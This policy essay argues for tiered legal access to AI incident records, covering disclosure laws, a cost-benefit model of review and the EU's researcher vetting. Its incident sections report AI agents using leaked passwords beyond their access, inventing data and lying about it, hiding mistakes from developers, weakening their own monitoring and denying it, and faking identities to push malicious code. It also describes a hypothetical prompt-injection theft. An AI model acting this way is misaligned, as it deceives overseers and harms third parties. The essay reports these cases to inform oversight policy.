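To its credit, OpenAI has also published cases that no victim had announced. Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported 19 such cases by the 16th, most of them from May or June. In one that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, a model needed county earnings data, so it searched for leaked passwords to a data service and logged in with one. When it failed to get the data, it invented nine figures and said it had copied them from a chart.

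Inventing figures for a user is dishonest, but it is not a critical safety incident. Other cases come closer to California's deception category. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote notes telling their later selves to hide mistakes, and one suggested being "transparent only if asked". On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

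SB 53 might not require a developer to report an agent that weakens its own monitoring and lies about it, though a regulator would surely want to know. The law requires the deception to be a means of getting around the controls, so a lie told afterwards might not count. The developer must also conclude that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI said the agents' behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. A company that honestly believed such behaviour was benign could decide it had nothing to report.

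### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

None of the three laws clearly required OpenAI to report this breach. Its effects were far below California's thresholds, New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the EU's rules do not obviously extend to a breach in Australia. Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government. California's SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other countries. New York's law refers more loosely to "other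 governmental entities".

This is a weakness of any rule that requires developers to report only to their home government. An agent can reach a computer anywhere, and the people who run that computer need to know quickly so they can check for damage, which a yearly anonymised summary would not help them do.

### What outside researchers found first

Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found evidence of similar behaviour in records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, without access to a developer's files. Between May 25 and June 21, agents that could not get data in the normal way tried to exploit weaknesses in three organisations' websites: a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the Australian case, an agent tested for a weakness minutes after a security service blocked its download.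 It then retrieved the same public file from a server that the institute used for testing.

None of these attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded. Transluce linked two of the three to the agents in the Hugging Face attack because the targets, tactics and timing matched. It also found the same pattern of escalation as early as March 6, more than nine weeks before the first note on OpenAI's message board.

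The March evidence shows that a developer's account can start too late and that outsiders can sometimes correct it. It does not prove that OpenAI knew about the problem and hid it, or even that its agents were responsible. Outsiders could correct the account only because the agents had left traces on a service that other people could search. They could not have done so for an agent that stayed on a developer's own network.

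No incident law clearly required anyone to report the failed attempts. Before New York's law and most of the EU's high-risk rules took effect, the public record of AI incidents therefore depended on what developers chose to publish, what victims noticed and what researchers happened to find.

### Near misses and internal use

In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests with internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those tests. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public tried it in an isolated environment, so no harm followed.

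Aviation regulators collect near misses like this one because the next might cause harm. The AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. California's deception category is the main exception, but it covers deception of the developer, not of an unrelated software maintainer. The institute published the case voluntarily, along with the total number of tests. The total makes the case unusually valuable because the other real-world disclosures that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied do not show how often agents behaved well.

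Disclosure rules only partly cover companies' internal use of their models. Many of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, before any customer was involved. SB 53 covers incidents during internal use if they meet its definition, and officials, but not the public, get regular summaries of the risks. The European Union's rules focus on what companies put on the market, so regulators there may hear about a dangerous internal model only after its release.

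The computing threshold leaves another gap, because a developer with a more efficient training method could make an equally capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the American duties would not apply to it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to this definition every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

### Why the totals will mislead

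Differing definitions will make official figures hard to compare. If a high-risk medical system gave bad advice and a patient died, the provider would have to report the death in Europe once the reporting duty took effect. California probably would not require a report, because nobody had lost control of the model. A model that hid its mistakes from its developer might be reportable in California but not in Europe. A jurisdiction could therefore appear to have more incidents only because its rules cover more kinds of incident.

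Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled when one incident ends and another begins. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, or as hundreds if each agent is counted separately. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat a coordinated group of agents as one incident. This is sensible for explaining what happened, but it hides how many agents took part.

Companies also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts found three cases in which its models reached real systems during security exercises, and a later review found a fourth. The monitor that caught GPT-5.6 Sol's notes about hiding mistakes covered only 20% of samples and took six weeks to find them. OpenAI has warned that its published cases do not show how often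 its models misbehave.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to the end of August to assess 24 countries, and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The countries were not a random sample, but people harmed by an AI agent could be in any of them.

### Why developers want secrecy

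Security is the best reason to restrict access. A report may describe an unrepaired flaw, a leaked password or a method others could copy. Charnock and colleagues made a similar point about safeguards, and California's legislature accepted the security argument when it exempted incident reports from disclosure. But most flaws stop being dangerous once they are repaired. OpenAI and Hugging Face published detailed accounts of their incident within months, which suggests that delaying disclosure would often protect security as well as permanent secrecy does.

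Privacy is a strong reason to protect customers' conversations, but a weaker reason to withhold logs from many of the 2026 incidents, because the agents were working on training exercises and tests. Those logs may still contain passwords or data belonging to the organisations the agents attacked, so somebody would have to check the logs before release. Checking costs money, but that doesn't justify withholding every log.

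A full transcript of a successful attack might teach criminals its methods even after the victim has repaired its systems. A developer can reasonably prefer to let only a few trusted experts examine such material, as OpenAI did with METR. But the developer can then choose experts it likes and decide what they see.

Several companies have been more open than the law required, but their first explanation of an incident is not always right. In July Anthropic described the incidents in its security exercises as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but until then outsiders without the transcripts had little basis for challenging the original account.

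### What Congress and the White House propose

Three proposals in Congress would give federal officials much deeper access. As of December 4, 2026, none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

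Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards for its evaluators to apply. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That would give developers a strong reason to hand over records, since a regulator could refuse to approve a model it did not understand. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice problems that a company had missed or decided not to report. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

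Only officials could use these powers. Journalists would benefit mainly because the new regulator would be part of a federal agency, so FOIA would cover its files unless Congress exempted them. To prevent disclosure, companies would probably rely on Exemption 4, which has been easier to use since 2019. An injured person might benefit more from the SAFE AI draft, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A lawsuit under that rule could give the person access to the company's records through discovery.

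The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply. The auditors could still see records that no reporter can obtain, but the voluntary accord gives the public no legal right to their findings.

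## Choosing the terms of an access regime for AI records

California and New York keep AI incident reports from the public, and the main proposals in Congress would give new powers mostly to officials. A legislature that wanted to let other people see AI records would have to decide who may ask, what they must show, who checks the request and what happens to the records afterwards. The older disclosure regimes offer plenty of evidence on these choices, but some of it doesn't apply to AI companies.

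### Who resembles the anonymous subscriber

A copyright subpoena exposes an anonymous person through a company that has little reason to resist. Cox, for example, gave up 28 subscribers' names under a subpoena that the clerk should never have issued. A demand for AI records usually reaches a developer that is defending itself and can afford good lawyers, so the developer is more likely to withhold too much, as Tesla did when it had nearly all its crash narratives redacted.

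The harms of disclosure also differ. An anonymous critic whose name is revealed can lose a job or a family, and no court can undo the disclosure. A company that has to describe a failed safety test risks embarrassment, lost business and lawsuits, some of which it may deserve. Trade secrets are an exception, because revealing them to a rival is also irreversible.

But a developer's files also contain information about people who resemble the anonymous subscriber. Users tell chatbots private things, victims appear in incident logs without their consent, and an engineer's warning about a flaw may include the engineer's name. These people depend on the developer to argue for them, as ChatGPT's users did in the *New York Times* case, but a developer has less reason to protect an employee whose warning proves that managers knew about a problem.

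Small start-ups and nonprofits that test models are also poorly placed to resist a demand.

AI records are also harder to interpret than a subscriber's name. An agent's log can run to thousands of steps, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the people involved in an incident may hold conflicting versions of it, with no single true account. One log might contain evidence of the company's negligence, a stranger's bank details and instructions for repeating an attack. An access law should set separate terms for each, even within the same document. Evidence about the company's conduct should be fairly easy to get, while personal details and working attack methods need much more protection.

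### A simple model of when review pays

Checking requests costs money and blocks some good ones, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. The following model is illustrative, and nobody has measured its values for AI records. It uses six quantities:

- p is the share of requests that are proper.
- B is the benefit of granting a proper request.
- H is the harm from granting an improper one.
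- s is the share of proper requests that pass review.
- f is the share of improper requests that pass review.
- k is the cost of reviewing one request.

If the holder must grant every request, the average value of a request is pB − (1 − p)H. With review, it is psB − (1 − p)fH − k. Review is therefore better than automatic disclosure when

(1 − p)(1 − f)H > p(1 − s)B + k

The left side is the harm that review prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when reviewers wrongly refuse proper requests, plus the cost of the review.

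Suppose that 90% of requests are proper and each proper request is worth 10 units. Reviewers pass 90% of the proper requests and 20% of the improper ones, and each review costs 2 units. The right side, which is the cost of review plus the value lost when proper requests are refused, is then 2.9 units per request. If an improper disclosure does 200 units of harm, the left side, which is the harm that review prevents, is 16 units and review is well worth its cost. If an improper disclosure does only 5 units of harm, the left side is 0.4 units and review is not worth its cost.

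| Average value per request | H = 200 | H = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose automatically | −11 | 8.5 |
| Review first | 2.1 | 6 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, review becomes worthwhile when an improper disclosure does about 36 units of harm. Nine requests in ten are proper in this case, so a regime can need review even when most of its users don't abuse it. For the mildly harmful records, review would be worthwhile only if more than 60% of requests were improper. A regulator that expects many automated requests for such records would do better to publish them.

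The model adds benefits and harms together, which may be unfair to victims because the people who benefit from a disclosure are seldom the people it harms. It also does not account for improper requesters learning what reviewers look for, which would make f rise over time. The model is mainly useful for showing that a single threshold for every kind of AI record would be a mistake.

### Who may ask, and what they must show

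A law could let anybody request everything, limit access to certain groups, or give access only to a regulator. Kwoka found that businesses made most requests to the FDA, which is a reason not to open complete logs to everybody. But if only a regulator can see the records, outsiders can't check the company or the regulator. The best arrangement is to give everybody a factual account of each incident and reserve fuller records for regulators, injured people and approved researchers.

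The required showing could be nothing, a sworn belief, specific facts or proof of a claim. It should rise with the sensitivity of the records:

- Anyone should be able to get the public account without giving a reason.
- An injured person should prove their identity and swear to what happened, when, and why they reasonably think the AI system was involved.
- A researcher should describe the project, its funding and how they will protect the data.
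- A regulator should show that the records are relevant to its powers, as it must now.

The injured person should have to swear to the accusation itself, which a copyright notice doesn't require. But the law shouldn't require proof that the AI system caused the injury, because the records may be the only way to find out whether it did.

### Who checks, and who hears about it

The possible reviewers are a clerk, the developer, the agency making the demand, an independent body or a judge. A clerk with a ministerial role can't weigh harm against benefit. An agency can police its own demands badly, as when customs officials used one to pursue a critical Twitter account. Developers have a conflict of interest, and some evidence from Europe suggests that this matters. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that when online platforms handled researchers' requests for public data themselves, some platforms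 stalled, and the platforms' application forms were inconsistent.

An independent reviewer with technical staff is the best choice to decide on access to sensitive records, and its decisions should be open to appeal in court. The reviewer should examine researchers' requests before the developer releases anything. A regulator's demand needs review only if the developer objects, which is the standard the Supreme Court set in *Patel*. An injured person could request their own records directly from the developer, and go to the reviewer if the developer refuses.

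A law could require notice only to the developer, or also to the people identified in the developer's records. Those people should receive a letter at least 21 days before anyone outside government sees their details. The letter should explain how to object, and do so more clearly than the one Lorraine Sullivan received.

Notifying every user in a sample of 20 million chats would be impractical, and finding their addresses might expose them further. In such cases the reviewer should require the developer to remove identifying details and should appoint a lawyer to argue for the users. Regulators may need to delay notice so that a suspect can't destroy evidence, but the reviewer should set an end date for the delay.

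### What the records cover and where they can go

An access regime could cover all relevant records, only the records a requester describes, or a standard incident file. Allowing requests for all relevant records invites overreach, like OpenAI's subpoena for all of Nathan Calvin's private communications about SB 53. If requesters must specify the records, they have to describe documents they have never seen. A standard file, with a right to ask for more, largely avoids both problems.

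Ezell and colleagues suggest much of what the file should contain. Besides the redacted log, the initial report would give the exact model and system version and the tools the agent could use. Investigators could also ask for records of what each tool returned to the agent. In serious cases, developers would let investigators examine the system on site or through a restricted connection. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of approvals, safeguards and oversight, since a management decision may cause an incident. These records are a useful addition because a log of the agent's actions can't show who approved its access to a bank account.

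The law should require developers to keep the facts separate from their later analysis and should protect only the analysis, much as courts in Kentucky and Florida limited the patient safety privilege.

A law could let requesters use disclosed records freely, make them promise to follow certain rules, or control access physically. Promises alone are hard to enforce, as section 512(h) shows. Researchers should therefore examine sensitive logs on secure machines and take away only their results. The reviewer could check those results for personal data and unfixed flaws, but should have no power to remove embarrassing findings.

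Injured people need more freedom, and should be able to show their own records to a lawyer, doctor, insurer, regulator or journalist. Regulators should be able to use everything they receive for enforcement.

### Costs, penalties and deadlines

Requesters, developers or taxpayers could pay for access. High fees would exclude most victims but would do little to deter a rival company. Low fees recover little of the cost, as the FDA's experience shows. Large developers should pay to prepare the standard incident file, and a levy on them should fund the reviewer. Small developers should be able to ask for a limit on the hours they must spend on a request. Commercial requesters should pay the full cost of anything beyond the public account.

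An access law needs penalties for both developers who withhold records and requesters who misuse them. Section 512(f) gives no remedy to someone unmasked by a false copyright claim, so the new law should let people sue over a misleading request or a breach of the use limits. A serious breach should also bar the requester from future access. Honest mistakes that a careful person might make should carry no penalty.

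A requester shouldn't be able to avoid review by withdrawing a bad demand. Homeland Security repeatedly withdrew its summonses before a judge could rule on them, so the reviewer needs the power to decide a case even after the demand is withdrawn, and to award costs. Developers should face daily fines for ignoring an order or giving a false answer. The fines should pause while a reviewer considers a reasonable objection, to avoid the problem that Jackson noticed in *Morton Salt*.

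An access regime can set deadlines with a vague word such as "expeditiously" or with a fixed number of days. Fixed deadlines are clearer, but FOIA has one and agencies often miss it. Missing a deadline should therefore have an automatic consequence. A developer could be fined for missing one, and the case could move to a judge if the reviewer is late. Automatic disclosure would be too dangerous, because the people in the records would suffer for someone else's delay.

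The most urgent deadline is for preserving evidence. A developer should have to stop deleting relevant records as soon as it receives a request or discovers an incident. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker may corrupt an agent so gradually that nobody notices in that time. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer for agents with riskier powers, such as making purchases. This would protect privacy better than storing everybody's conversations for years.

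### Vetted researchers in Europe

The EU already has an access regime with strict vetting. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to get data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a company for data that is already public on its service, or ask a regulator to obtain data that isn't. They must qualify as "vetted" only for the non-public data.

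According to the European Commission (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, be able to keep data secure and request only the data they need. Their project must study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, or how well companies reduce those risks. They must also publish the results free of charge. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page by Croatia's regulator HAKOM, adds that they must disclose who funds the project.

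The procedure for non-public data works as follows:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base.
2. The researcher's own regulator can assess the application, but the company's regulator makes the decision.
3. If it approves, the regulator asks the company for the data on the researcher's behalf.
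4. The company provides access or asks the regulator to change the request.
5. The regulator continues to oversee the project and can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, as Mondaq explains.

Much of the work falls on Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

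Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, part of a team of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid political content had spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected their application on February 19, after about 80 working days.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) explains that the application failed on five of seven points. The team hadn't adequately shown its independence from commercial interests, its security, or its need for the data and time periods it had requested. It also couldn't prove that its members were university researchers, because it had submitted documents in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards.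 They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

That is good advice for a large university, but it would exclude many smaller ones. A fairer system would let applicants supply missing documents or translations before refusing them. It could also approve an institution's security arrangements once, so that applicants had to justify only the data they requested for each new project.

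The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, some of them about AI features. In 2003 the record industry obtained about 30 times as many subpoenas in less than half the time. Strict vetting clearly prevents a flood of requests, but by mid-September it seemed to have prevented access as well. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, said in a conference speech that regulators had not yet approved any application for non-public data.

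One report appears to conflict with this. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* on September 4 that the research group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. But AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request, which it made in the first week of the new rules. The request was probably still pending. In the model, a review that approves nobody adds the burden of checking without any of the benefits of access, so Europe's system isn't justified until it approves some good projects.

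Researchers may still face difficulties after approval. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these need not be complete. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that regulators and researchers will have little chance to verify a company's objection to a request. TikTok has argued that looser data safeguards for researchers could conflict with EU privacy law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. An AI access law should require a complete index of record types and penalise omissions.

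Article 40 will soon apply to a major AI product. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). This was the first time it had put a chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Researchers could then request data on, for example, how ChatGPT chooses its sources. It is less clear whether they could study ordinary chats that don't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess.

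This is still far from a general right to AI safety records. It isn't clear that Article 40 would cover an internal research model like the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. A reporter who isn't affiliated with a research institution can't become a vetted researcher, and neither can a victim who only wants to know what happened.

### One incident, four requests

Suppose an AI agent does the bookkeeping for small businesses. A thief emails a bakery an invoice with hidden instructions, and the agent sends the thief $40,000 and a file with the bank details of the bakery's 14 employees. The same trick works on 11 other customers. The developer discovers the thefts the next day and repairs the flaw nine days later. According to its records, an update had weakened the filter for hidden instructions, and an engineer had warned about the weaker filter before the release.

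Under the terms recommended here, a regulator, the bakery's owner, a university researcher and a journalist would receive different parts of the record.

| Requester | What they must show | What they receive | What they may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Relevance to its powers | A report within 72 hours, then complete logs for all 12 customers, the filter's design and history, and the engineer's warning | Investigate, bring a case and warn others, but not publish personal data or working safeguards |
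| Bakery's owner | Identity and a sworn account of the loss | Within 30 days, the log of the bakery's own account, the dates of the update and repair, and the fact that somebody had warned the company | Use it in a claim and discuss it publicly, without exposing employees' details |
| Researcher | Institution, project, funding and data security | Logs of the 12 thefts without names, and a sample of cases in which the filter worked | Study them on secure machines and publish the results |
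| Journalist | Nothing | A public account of the cause, the product version, the number of victims, the total loss, the repair and the earlier warning, with a list of what is missing | Anything |

The researcher needs the cases where the filter worked to estimate how often it fails. The regulator needs the attack's exact wording immediately to warn other companies, but the bakery's owner should not get it until the developer has fixed the flaw.

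The engineer's warning is the hardest item to classify. It would help the owner in a lawsuit, but the engineer may fear retaliation. Since the warning came before the thefts, it is part of the factual record and shouldn't count as protected analysis. The public account can mention it without naming the engineer, and the owner can ask a judge for the full text if the case goes to court. Colleagues may still guess who wrote it, so the engineer also needs legal protection from retaliation.

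The log contains the bank details of the bakery's employees, so the developer should tell them about the theft at once, even though they haven't requested anything. Neither the researcher nor the journalist needs to know who the employees are.

The journalist would receive the least, though much more than California or New York allows today. The list of missing items would help the journalist ask the reviewer for more, such as the text of the warning. The owner could also agree to share the bakery's records, which is one reason the law should let victims speak freely.

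### Would tiers entrench secrecy?

Critics could object that a law with several tiers of access gives officials and approved experts the interesting records and everyone else only a summary. A regulator that can see everything may also care less about what the public sees. The safety notices that the US nuclear regulator decided not to publish show the risk is real.

The best protection is to make restrictions expire. Details of a flaw should become public after the developer repairs it, or 90 days after the developer discovers the incident, unless the reviewer finds a specific reason to wait longer. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose that developers give certain facts about internal models to auditors and regulators first, then publish them after a short delay. Personal details should stay private, and a few attack methods may have to as well. For everything else, the developer should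 have to justify continued secrecy.

Restricted access can also produce better public information. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He could not have found them from a summary. Anthropic cooperated voluntarily, but a law would be needed to secure such access at companies that refuse.

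Even with these protections, tiered access would keep some embarrassing facts hidden for longer than an open records law would. That is a real drawback, but a law that opened complete agent logs to everyone would expose users and victims, and would probably lead companies to keep fewer logs.

### Would review take too long?

European experience supports this objection too. Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025), in *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, found that early data requests moved too slowly for urgent risks in 2024, a year of major elections. An answer that takes 80 working days is also little help to someone whose bank account an AI agent has just emptied.

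Delay can make review worse than refusing every request, even when the records are dangerous. Suppose that in the high-harm example delay halves the benefit of every proper request that passes. The average value of review would fall from 2.1 to about −2, which is still better than automatic disclosure but worse than refusing everyone. To improve on refusal, a slow reviewer would need to become faster or catch more of the improper requests.

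The law can avoid much of the delay by reserving advance review for the records that need it. In the bakery case, the regulator gets its first report in three days, and the public account needs no approval. The owner's request goes to the reviewer only if the developer objects. The researcher would wait longest, but a university with approved security arrangements could reasonably expect a decision within 40 working days, half the time the Dutch team waited. The developer would have to preserve the logs throughout, so the evidence would still exist even if the decision was slow.
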